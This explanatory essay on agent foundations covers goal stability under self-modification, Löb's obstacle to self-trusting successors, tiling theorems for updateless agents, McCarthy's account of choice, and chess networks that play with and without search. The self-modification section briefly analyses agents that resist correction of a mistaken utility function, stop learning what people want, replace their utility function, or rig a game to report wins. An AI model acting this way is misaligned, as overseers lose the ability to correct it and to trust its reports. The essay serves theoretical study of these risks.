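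A satisficer is capable of self-approval, but being a satisficer is not reflectively stable. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level, say 10, and otherwise does nothing. It can approve another satisficer that it expects to achieve 12, but it can also approve a maximiser that it expects to achieve 30, or any other program that it expects to reach 10. If each rewrite had a 90 percent chance of producing another satisficer, the chance that ten rewrites in a row did so would be only about 35 percent.

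An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and expects to meet predictors won't approve a successor that also uses CDT. It will write one that uses a different decision rule. An agent that maximises paperclips will ordinarily approve only code that keeps maximising paperclips, since other code would make fewer of them, so its goal is reflectively stable. A paperclip maximiser that uses CDT and expects to meet predictors will therefore drop its decision rule and keep its goal.

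An agent may choose to give up a goal when doing so serves that goal better. Suppose the agent could make a million paperclips by itself, and a stranger offers to make a billion if the agent stops wanting them. The agent would accept, because more paperclips would be made.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem and identified cases where it fails. In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the policy or utility function it will use next. There are three ways it might value an action:

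Hedonistic: E[u_next + γ · V(present policy)]

Ignorant: E[u_now + γ · V(present policy)]

Realistic: E[u_now + γ · V(next policy)]

E is the expected value, and u_now and u_next are the agent's utility functions before and after the action. V is the value of the future if the policy in brackets makes the later choices, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later utility.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on this, let γ be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 on every move adds up to 10. Say that the agent averages 0.5 per move while it is trying to win, and would average 0.1 if it stopped caring. From the next move onward, the three kinds of agent value their options like this:

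| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it scores the future by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing the moves, so it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse.

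Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It may still rewrite its code to run faster.

So an agent keeps its goals if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. The proof also needs a third assumption, modification-independence. The agent's utility function must not favour or penalise a change to the agent, and the agent must believe that what it observes depends on its actions in the world, not on which policy or utility function it has installed. The stranger's offer breaks this assumption by rewarding a change of goal. A predictor that scans the agent's code also breaks it, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the causal reasoner's decision to rewrite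 itself.

Designers won't always welcome an agent that keeps its goals. If they got its utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it will prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as altering the chess program to report a win after every move.

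The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how each modification would change its behaviour. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) want to drop this assumption in *Understanding Trust*. They follow Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's Vingean principle, that a theory of trust between an agent and its successor should not require the agent to be able to predict the successor's actions. You can similarly be confident that a chess champion will beat you without being able to predict their moves. The tiling problem is to find conditions under which an agent's properties persist from one version to the next, like a pattern repeated across a floor. An obvious approach is for the agent to prove that its successor will choose well.

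### Löb's theorem and the shrinking line of successors

Let T be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write □P for "T proves P". You might expect T to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this only expresses that T's proofs are reliable. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can vouch for its proofs of P only when it already proves P. The argument has four steps:

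1. There is a sentence L that refers to itself, such that T proves L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. T can therefore prove that a proof of L would yield a proof of □L → P. A proof of L would also yield a proof of □L, and the two together would yield a proof of P. So T proves □L → □P.
3. If T also proves □P → P, it follows that T proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L.
4. T has now proved L, so it can also prove □L. With □L → P from the previous step, this gives P.

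*Working through a small tiling result*, a LessWrong post from 2025, applies the theorem to a program that is either offered chocolate or shown another program's code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program and all its successors to accept the chocolate. A program is called good if every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts with it accepts the chocolate. The natural design is a program that accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor only if it can prove in T that the successor is good.

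Suppose there are three generations of agents. A has this design, B is an exact copy of A, and C is whatever program B may later have to judge.

1. A accepts B only if T proves that B is good.
2. B will accept any C that T proves is good. To prove that B is good, T must therefore prove, for every possible C, that if T proves C is good, then C is good.
3. One possible C is a program that refuses chocolate, so T must prove this implication for the refuser as well.
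4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that the refuser is good.
5. T also proves that the refuser is not good, because it refuses chocolate. So T is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, A has to reject its own copy, B. Yet B is good, as anyone who trusts T's proofs can see.

A could get further by starting with a stronger system. Let T₁ be T together with the assumption that whatever T proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ together with the same assumption about T₁. If A relies on T₂, it can accept a B that relies on T₁, and B can accept a C that relies on T. But C can't accept a copy of itself. It could accept a simple program that takes chocolate and never accepts a successor, but then the rewriting would stop. Starting with a hundred levels only postpones this by about a hundred generations. Each version can also prove less than the one before it, although the designer wanted rewriting to make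 later versions more capable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and found technical ways to avoid the descent. One, based on an idea of Fallenstein's, leaves the level as an unknown number. Every generation uses the same system and relies on its successor at one level lower, but the countdown doesn't run out because it has no fixed starting point. They regarded this as a partial solution and left open how agents that reason with probabilities should approve successors.

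A simpler remedy in the chocolate post changes what A has to prove. A program counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are good in this same sense. To accept B, A needs to prove that whenever T proves C is good, T proves C is good. This is trivially true, so A accepts its copy.

A gets less assurance in return. It knows that B will accept the chocolate, and that T will prove the same of any C that B accepts. But A can't conclude within T that C really will accept the chocolate, because Löb's theorem blocks that step. Only someone who already trusts T can conclude that the whole line is safe. The remedy is also brittle, because A still rejects a harmless program that accepts successors if it finds a proof that a proof of their goodness exists.

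### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect its successor to do well to approve it, without proving that all the successor's conclusions are true. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning but, as Demski and colleagues observe, he didn't show that a probabilistic agent would approve a copy of itself.

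Such an agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs, which can also lead to paradoxes. One example is the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 1/2". If the agent knows it assigned 0.3, it knows that the sentence is true and should have assigned 1. If the agent knows it assigned 0.7, it knows that the sentence is false and should have assigned 0.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in 2013 how to avoid this by making the agent's self-knowledge very slightly imprecise. Under their reflection principle, if the agent's probability for a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, then

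P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The agent is certain that its probability lies within every such interval, however narrow, but need not be certain of the exact value. The paradoxical sentence then gets a probability of exactly 1/2, and the agent can't tell whether its probability is slightly below that. This shows that beliefs can describe themselves almost perfectly without contradiction. But a real agent can't use the system, because it can't feasibly compute the probabilities.

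A logical inductor gives probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016, and it is computable, though still impractical. It requires only that the inductor's beliefs be hard to exploit for a trader with limited computing power. The usual test of rational beliefs is stricter, because beliefs fail it if any bookmaker could offer bets that the believer would accept and be sure to lose money on. Failing that test isn't a sign of irrationality when the bookmaker knows every consequence of your beliefs and you don't.

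According to a comment under *Working through a small tiling result*, a logical inductor comes to trust itself in the long run. It expects its future probabilities to agree with its current ones, and if it learns that a later version will give an event probability p, its own probability for the event tends toward p. But any finite stretch of its beliefs may still be badly wrong. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a particular problem for an updateless agent, which keeps acting on its prior.

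*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to prove a tiling theorem from this kind of self-trust. The proof needs the agent to trust its future beliefs in a stronger sense, and this stronger trust doesn't hold in general. The post identifies a special condition under which it might hold, but leaves open whether logical inductors satisfy that condition.

### Tiling theorems for updateless agents

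Demski and colleagues proved tiling theorems for both versions of UDT. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if, given a set of possible modifications, it doesn't prefer to make any of them.

UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. This assumption is a version of the fairness condition that excludes the Alphabetical Box. The proof is short. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way outwardly without it, so the two policies are worth the same. But this involves little trust, because UDT1.1 settles all its future actions in one calculation and never has to rely on a later self it can't predict.

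The original UDT (UDT1.0) fits the Vingean principle better because it chooses each response separately, but this is also why Dai's two numbered copies failed to coordinate. The same fault can leave an agent with the worse of two options. Suppose you ask an agent twice to press a red or a green button, telling it which turn it is on and erasing its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other press is red, then pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. The agent would choose to rewrite itself to press green on both turns.

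A tiling theorem for UDT1.0 therefore has to assume that such problems don't arise. In the most informative version, the agent knows that its later self will use UDT1.0 but not what that self will do. This version also assumes that a self-modification can change the response to only one other observation, and that the response has the same value whether it is forced or chosen. The proof shows that the agent can do no better by forcing a response than by leaving the choice to its later self.

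Demski and colleagues find "faith in joint argmax" the hardest of their assumptions to defend. The agent must not underestimate the value of the best pair of responses, even though it doesn't yet know which pair that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimates have to be as good as if it could predict its own actions.

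A follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows for errors in these estimates. If the agent may underestimate the value of the best pair by up to ε, it will prefer a self-modification by at most ε, because the error enters the proof once and nothing later amplifies it. The paper then describes an agent that learns from the results of its choices, whose average error and average preference for modifying itself both tend to zero over time. This argument assumes that the agent's response to one observation is not evidence about its response to another. Without that assumption, the agent must accept a weaker standard of optimality or commit itself to exploring.

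An average error that tends to zero is not very reassuring when a single mistake can be permanent. The agent could be badly wrong on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and its average error would still tend to zero. If it rewrote itself on round 1,000, it might never correct the mistake. Demski and colleagues expected a limit of this kind, since an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is if it never finishes observing the consequences.

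These theorems also treat self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work as intended. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may disrupt the agent's computation. *What comes with cheap math?* describes a project with Anson Berns that models trust between logical inductors and uses the AI model Claude to verify the results in the proof checker Lean.

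### What the obstacle counts against

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. This is a serious problem for an agent that won't accept a successor without a proof, but it doesn't show that the agent would prefer some other decision rule, because an agent that can't prove its copy is good may also be unable to prove that something else is better.

Whether an agent counts as trusting itself depends on where we put the burden of proof. If A needs a proof before it accepts a copy but needs none to keep running, it treats the same code differently depending on whether the code is a successor. If it also needs a proof to keep running, it can't justify leaving its own code unchanged. Demski and colleagues instead count an agent as trusting itself until it finds a modification it prefers. By that standard, a cautious program that never finds a provably better modification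 trusts itself, although it may never improve. Part of the difference between the Löbian obstacle and the new theorems therefore comes from a change in what counts as approval.

Using probabilities doesn't remove every limit, either. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic check that always reaches a verdict on a proposed update can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such check, there is a program that does badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A check that tosses coins also can't be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update. If it could, an ordinary program could simulate all the possible tosses, follow the more probable verdict, and always be right, which the first result rules out.

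A perfect check is possible if there are finitely many proposals and we care only about how programs score within a fixed running time. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while true performance falls.

This result is compatible with reflective consistency. An agent can avoid bad updates by using a check that also rejects some good ones, and it can approve successors of its own kind without recognising every improvement. However, an agent that trusts its successor may still be unable to find the best possible one.

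There is also a reason to keep the requirement even though it is hard to meet. In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that a collection of decisions belongs to a single agent because the decisions serve a shared purpose and don't work against each other. An agent that expects to undo its successor's choices, or to have its own undone, lacks that unity whether it reasons with proofs or probabilities. The theorems show that an updateless agent can have this unity in fair problems if it coordinates with itself and estimates the value of its future choices well. Nobody has yet shown this for an agent that a designer could build in practice.

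## Game programs that search and game programs that look up the move

Two programs can play noughts and crosses identically even though only one of them weighs its options. The first lists the legal moves, works out where each would lead and plays the one with the best outcome. The second looks up its move in a table with an entry for every position. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so the table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries. If someone fills in the table by running the first program on every position, an opponent can't tell the two programs apart by their moves.

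John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used this example in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) to explain a simple kind of free will. He says the program that compares moves has it and the program with the table doesn't. His criterion concerns how a system works inside, so behaviour alone can't settle whether the system meets it.

### McCarthy's two-part mechanism

McCarthy wanted a notion of free will that would fit a deterministic machine. He split the decision mechanism into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their results, and the second picks the action whose result the agent prefers and carries it out.

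He writes this in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the agent does a in situation s. For an agent with just two possible actions, the formulas are:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)), otherwise a₂

By the first formula, the actor does whatever Choose returns. The second makes Choose return the action with the preferred result.

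McCarthy's example is greedy John. In situation S₀, action A₁ leads to S₁, where John has $2 million, and action A₂ leads to S₂, where he has $1 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer, so he prefers S₁ to S₂. The function Choose therefore returns A₁, so John does A₁ in S₀.

The facts about Result don't determine what John will do. Only the two formulas, together with John's preference, rule out A₂. So John's deterministic decision process uses a nondeterministic theory. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options.

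McCarthy regards a result as an approximation that the agent uses to make decisions, so it doesn't have to describe the world fully. He thinks finding the right kind of approximation is part of building human-level AI. He also considers a more general version in which the agent prefers one action to another directly, without computing any results. He has doubts about this version, because he can't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between the situations they lead to.

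On this account, you exercise free will when you weigh the risk of a scratched eye before deciding whether to push through some bushes, but not when you blink. Practice often replaces such comparisons with automatic reactions, so a skilled person may have less of this kind of free will in a familiar task than a beginner.

### Finding out what an animal does inside

McCarthy believed that almost no animals compare the consequences of different actions, and he proposed an experiment to test whether apes do. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or right. The prize hits a baffle that deflects it to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, and the experimenter resets the baffle before each trial.

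With one baffle, the ape could learn which way to move the lever for each setting. McCarthy therefore suggests six baffles, which have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of settings. The ape trains on 32 of them. If it then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks we could reasonably conclude that it can predict the successive bounces. An ape that guessed would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of getting all 32 right.

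If the ape succeeded, that would show it had not memorised a table of settings, but it might still have used a general rule without imagining where the prize would go. For example, if each baffle either swaps left and right or has no effect, depending on its position, the ape could succeed by noticing whether the number of swapping baffles was odd.

McCarthy's suggestion for frogs is more direct, because it involves examining the frog's brain. Suppose an area of the brain responds differently to different kinds of fly in the frog's mouth. If that area responded in the same way, but weakly, when the frog only saw a fly, we could interpret this as the frog imagining the taste. If a frog that saw two flies imagined each in turn and chose consistently by taste, McCarthy would accept that it was comparing consequences.

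### Salamon's four puzzles

Salamon's could/should agent, which lists alternatives, estimates the payoff of each and takes the highest-rated one, is close to McCarthy's mechanism. Her definition places no restriction on the list or the estimates. A program that gave every chess move a random payoff and played the highest would qualify, although it would play terribly. Thermostats, rivers and evolution don't qualify, even though they all change the world in particular ways. Salamon finds four things puzzling about these agents:

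1. They are common. People, some other animals, game programs and scheduling software all work roughly this way, which suggests that the design is useful.
2. The natural explanation of why it is useful doesn't work. People imagine that the agent faces several real options and gains by picking the best. But the agent is a deterministic physical system that will go through only one sequence of movements, some of which we call "examining alternatives". It isn't clear why it should do better than a deterministic system with some other design.
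3. The payoff estimates of real agents presumably have useful properties, but it isn't clear what those properties are or how to compute estimates that have them.
4. If an agent is certain to take one action, then asking what would happen if it took another is asking about something impossible. The agent needs a meaning of "if" that doesn't lead it to predict a breach of the laws of physics.

Readers questioned how much the first puzzle shows. If this way of deciding evolved only once, and people then wrote programs that imitate their own reasoning, all the examples may have a single origin. Another reader suspected that chess has had too much influence on how people think about AI. The rules of chess supply a list of moves, but an animal foraging in a forest has none. Something has to turn a continuous range of possible movements into options such as "lie low" or "hunt smaller prey" before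 the animal can compare them. Chess is therefore useful for studying how a system compares options, but not how it arrives at them.

### "Could" as a label on reachable states

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, had already partly answered the second and fourth puzzles. He describes a simple planning program that has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The program labels every state it can get to with one action "reachable", then repeats this from each of those states. If the goal gets the label, the program has a plan. For example, someone who knows one road from San Jose to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley can work out, without driving, that Berkeley is reachable from San Jose.

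The program has to label its own basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar and that "could" is what this label feels like from the inside. "I could jump off that cliff" means roughly that I would go over the edge if I chose to. This can be true even if the way my brain works means I will never choose to. "Could" can also express probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that I could have one whenever I wanted.

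A deterministic program needs such labels because it hasn't yet computed its output when it compares the options. It calculates that one output would lead to X and another to Y, ranks Y higher, and only then returns the second output. It can't skip the comparison and go straight to the only output it could ever produce, because the comparison determines which output that is. Similarly, a program that looks for the smallest factor of 91 has to try 2, 3 and 5 before it gets to 7, even though the answer is fixed from the start.

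Whoever filled in the table for noughts and crosses had to compare moves, even though a program that uses the table doesn't. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built programs that play chess endings with five or fewer pieces by looking up positions in tables. One of Salamon's readers argued that any program that picks good moves straight from the board would likewise have to contain the results of earlier simulations in some form. So Yudkowsky's argument shows that something has to compare the alternatives, but not that the player has to do it during the game.

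The fourth puzzle remains for agents that reason about themselves. The rules of chess determine what would follow from a move that the program won't make. But when a program reasons by strict proof about its own output, the assumption that it gives an output it won't give is false, and a false assumption logically implies anything.

### Pebbles and compressed tables

Some readers doubted that could/should agents really differ from other things. One argued that even a pebble fits the definition, because the laws of physics determine what it would do in any conditions, and its tendency to settle where its energy is lowest resembles a preference. We could therefore describe the pebble as considering every possible movement, giving a value of zero to those that would break the laws of physics, and making the one that is left.

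Others replied that we have to look inside the system. A chess computer contains physical states that represent the available moves and the score of each. As far as anyone knows, a pebble contains no such states. The alternatives and their values exist only in the mind of the person who describes the pebble that way.

McCarthy (2000) distinguishes having options from knowing about them. In the first sense, what a machine can do depends only on its place in a larger system. Suppose a machine sends a number to a counter, which starts at zero and never goes down. The machine's design makes it send 2, so the counter will never show 1. But if you cut the wire and sent a 1 yourself, the counter would show 1. McCarthy concludes that the machine can put the counter at 1, but won't. We can establish this without looking inside the machine, so a pebble could have options in the same sense. Knowing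 about one's options requires the right kind of internal structure.

The reader who raised the pebble objection agreed that it is easy to see how a chess program represents its alternatives, but thought it would be hard to say in general what counts as evidence that something represents alternatives.

Another reader regarded an agent as a highly compressed form of a table that gives the same responses. This is true of its outward behaviour, but the table can be too large to store. A table for noughts and crosses is small enough, but McCarthy considered one for chess infeasible with more than five pieces on the board. A program that plays well in positions nobody has recorded must do more than retrieve stored answers. McCarthy conjectured that successful chess programs must at least compare the consequences of different moves. When he wrote this, every program that played the full game looked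 ahead.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, investigated how well a neural network could play without looking ahead. They collected positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading search program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. They then trained networks to predict Stockfish's judgements, using three designs:

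| Design | What the network predicts | How the program picks a move |
|---|---|---|
| State values | The chance of winning from a position | It evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the worst for the opponent |
| Action values | The chance of winning after a given move | It scores each legal move and picks the highest |
| Behavioural cloning | Which move Stockfish would choose | It picks the most probable move |

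The first design closely matches McCarthy's formulas, because the rules of chess give the result of each move and the network gives the preference between results. The second resembles the more general version of the formulas that he doubted, because it scores moves without computing the positions they lead to. Behavioural cloning comes closest to a direct reaction.

The largest network, which had 270 million parameters and used action values, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues describe this rating as grandmaster level. On the Elo scale used here, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64 percent.

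This shows that a program can play very well without following sequences of moves. The program still scores every legal move by its chance of winning and plays the one with the highest score, so it is a could/should agent by Salamon's definition and not a counterexample to the claim that good chess programs weigh their options.

A program that outputs its move directly is a better test. Among small networks with 9 million parameters, behavioural cloning solved 65.7 percent of a set of puzzles, compared with 77.5 percent for state values and 83.3 percent for action values. However, the action-value network had far more training data, because each position provides many scored moves and only one best move. Further tests largely confirmed that this explained its advantage.

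Ruoss and colleagues also tested two existing programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, that learned by playing against themselves. Each has a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which evaluates positions. The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs, so they aren't comparable with the 2895 against people:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | Both, with search |
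|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Comparing moves with the value network beats playing the policy network's first choice by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation, since each move needs its own evaluation. Search adds more than 400 points to either. But Leela's policy network did almost as well on its own as the 270-million-parameter network, which scored 2299 in the same tournament. If playing at that level counts as success, McCarthy's conjecture is false unless the policy network compares moves internally.

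When the 270-million-parameter network's five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent, and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. Without this help, it could fail to finish a game that it was winning. In one position, a smaller network chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, because both were in the top category of its scale. It had no memory of its previous moves, so nothing ensured that it would continue toward the same checkmate.

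The large network's rating was only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), nobody has evaluated networks of this kind at the slow time controls of classical chess.

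Search still makes a large difference. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has a rating of 1,658 when it plays its network's first choice and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searching added only 137 points. In tests for *CHSM8* (2026), the program ChessLFM gained about 310 points from search but took 30 times as long per move. The strongest programs still search, including Stockfish and Leela, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists at 3,652 and 3,444 as of April 2026. Better networks also make better search programs. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a new network for Leela that plays strongly without search. With search added, versions of Leela with this type of network finished ahead of Stockfish and other programs in several elite tournaments.

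McCarthy guessed in 2000 that a program as good as IBM's Deep Blue, but using a millionth of the computation, would need a more elaborate way of handling choices. It might, for example, reason about the whole set of legal moves as well as about each move. Networks that play without search handle choices more simply and look at far fewer positions, but they aren't a fair test of his guess because a large network does a great deal of arithmetic for each position.

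### Looking for alternatives inside the network

Leela's policy network produces its move probabilities in one pass, so any look-ahead would have to happen inside the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

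The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then replaced one square's values in the first run with those from the second. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example), the correct first move became much less likely. On average, the effect would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. They also trained a simple program to read the second move from the network's internal values, and it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when they used an untrained network.

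This is strong evidence that the network represents later moves and uses them to choose the first one. But Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play or only follows one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested for comparison with 609 puzzles in which the network was divided between two good lines. Interfering with the first move of one line made the network more likely to choose the other, and interfering with a later move often had the same effect. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

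Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network and identified the internal features that most influenced each of its two most probable moves. The two sets of features overlapped by only 7.05 percent on average, and by 1.63 percent when the network strongly favoured one move. This looks like the internal representation of alternatives that the reply to the pebble objection required. But part of the separation may come from the network's design, because it calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

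McCarthy's mechanism also requires the agent to take the action whose result it prefers, and Leela's policy network doesn't reliably do this. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have played at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

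The network also evaluates positions, and in 97.0 percent of these puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. A program that chose between the two moves by comparing those evaluations would therefore almost always have been right. The training method doesn't explain these errors either, since the search that supplies Leela's training targets favored the correct move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. So a network can represent where its moves lead, and even evaluate the results correctly, without using that information to choose its move.

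### World models without a choosing step

Several theorems show that sufficiently capable agents must have some knowledge of how their world works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that performs a decision task well under a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of what produces its data. This holds regardless of the agent's architecture or how it was trained. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals, and give an algorithm for recovering the model from an agent's choices.

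An agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose a button opens a door 70 percent of the time, and an agent will press it ten times. Before it starts, you ask it to bet on whether the door will open more than six times. The better bet is yes, which wins about 65 percent of the time. If you ask about more than seven times instead, the better bet is no, which wins about 62 percent of the time. An agent that always bets correctly will switch from yes to no between six and seven, so you can infer that it treats the chance of the door opening as roughly 70 percent.

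The theorems have limits. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can make perfect short-sighted choices without learning how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another. A chess network has only one goal, so a result about agents with many goals doesn't automatically apply to it. The term "world model" is loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that we can regard even a policy that maps observations to actions as containing an implicit model.

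The theorems also don't show that a capable agent must have a separate step for comparing the results of its actions. The algorithm recovers the model from what the agent does, so it would recover the same model from any agent that made the same choices. An enormous table listing the right action for every combination of situation and goal would contain a world model in this sense, even though an agent using the table would never compare two actions.

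## Designing Joe: when a maker should build an agent that weighs its options

A table can list the right action for every situation, so a designer needs a reason to build an agent that compares actions itself. Salamon looked for that reason from the designer's side. A maker wants an agent called Joe to win as much as possible on her behalf, and she cares how he works inside only because it affects how much he wins. She already weighs options when she picks a design, but that doesn't explain why she should want Joe to weigh them too.

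### From a bundle of wires to the maker's own reasoning

If the maker assumes nothing about the world Joe will enter, she has no reason to expect the best Joe to think at all. Anything she builds will have physical effects, and the most useful object might be a bundle of wires that nobody would call an agent. For instance, if she wants to stop a pipe from freezing, the best Joe may be a coil that warms it.

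Salamon then adds the policy-equivalence assumption, which is that only Joe's policy affects the outcome. His actions can have effects, and so can the actions he would have taken on other observations, because a predictor may respond to them. But two Joes with the same policy bring in the same winnings, whatever is inside them. The maker can therefore give Joe any wiring she likes, as long as it produces the right actions. The rest of the argument has four steps:

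1. The maker can work out, by her own decision rule, which policy she would most like Joe to have.
2. Working this out is a computation, so she can build a device that performs it.
3. Under the policy-equivalence assumption, putting the device inside Joe costs her nothing.
4. Joe then receives an observation, computes the policy she would have chosen for him and does what it prescribes.

This Joe is a could/should agent who, in Salamon's phrase, inherits his counterfactuals from his maker. His "coulds" are the policies she could have given him. His estimate of what would happen if he followed a policy is her estimate of what would happen if she built an agent with that policy.

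That gives Joe's "if" a meaning, which addresses one of Salamon's puzzles about deterministic agents. When Joe asks what would happen if he took an action he is certain not to take, he is asking what would happen if his maker had chosen a different design. But his maker may be deterministic too, in which case she was never going to choose that design. The argument doesn't explain where her counterfactuals come from.

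Salamon also considers a maker who, instead of reasoning causally, thinks of herself as fixing the output of an algorithm that several agents run. For example, she might believe she is choosing the program that both she and Clippy, an imaginary paperclip maximiser, will send into a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. As long as the results depend only on the algorithm's output, she too can put her own reasoning inside Joe.

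### Which Joes take one box and pay Omega

Salamon concludes that Joe will follow updateless decision theory (UDT), so he will take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging. If his maker follows causal decision theory (CDT), this conclusion holds only when events happen in the right order.

In Newcomb's problem, Joe's maker is in the same position as a causal reasoner that can edit its own code. She builds a one-boxing Joe if the predictor will scan him later, but a two-boxing Joe if the predictor has already filled the boxes, perhaps after studying her.

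In counterfactual mugging, it matters when Omega makes its prediction and whether the maker knows how the coin landed. The table shows what a causal maker expects to gain by building a Joe who pays instead of one who refuses:

| Situation when she designs Joe | Gain from a Joe who pays | Joe she builds |
|---|---|---|
| Omega will examine Joe later, and she doesn't know how the coin landed | $4,950 | Pays |
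| Omega has already made its prediction, and she doesn't know how the coin landed | −$50 | Refuses |
| Omega will examine Joe later, and she knows the coin landed tails | −$100 | Refuses |

In all three situations, the coin may already have landed, but that alone doesn't stop the maker from building a Joe who pays. A maker who follows UDT builds one in all three, because she still gives weight to heads and treats Omega's prediction as depending on the policy she picks.

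So Salamon's claim is right for updateless makers but too strong for causal ones. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish two ideas in UDT: that an agent chooses policies, and that its choice determines the output of its algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A causal maker can build Joe to choose policies, but he will rank them by their causal effects as she would have judged them on the day she designed him. The same is true of the successor that a causal reasoner creates when it rewrites itself.

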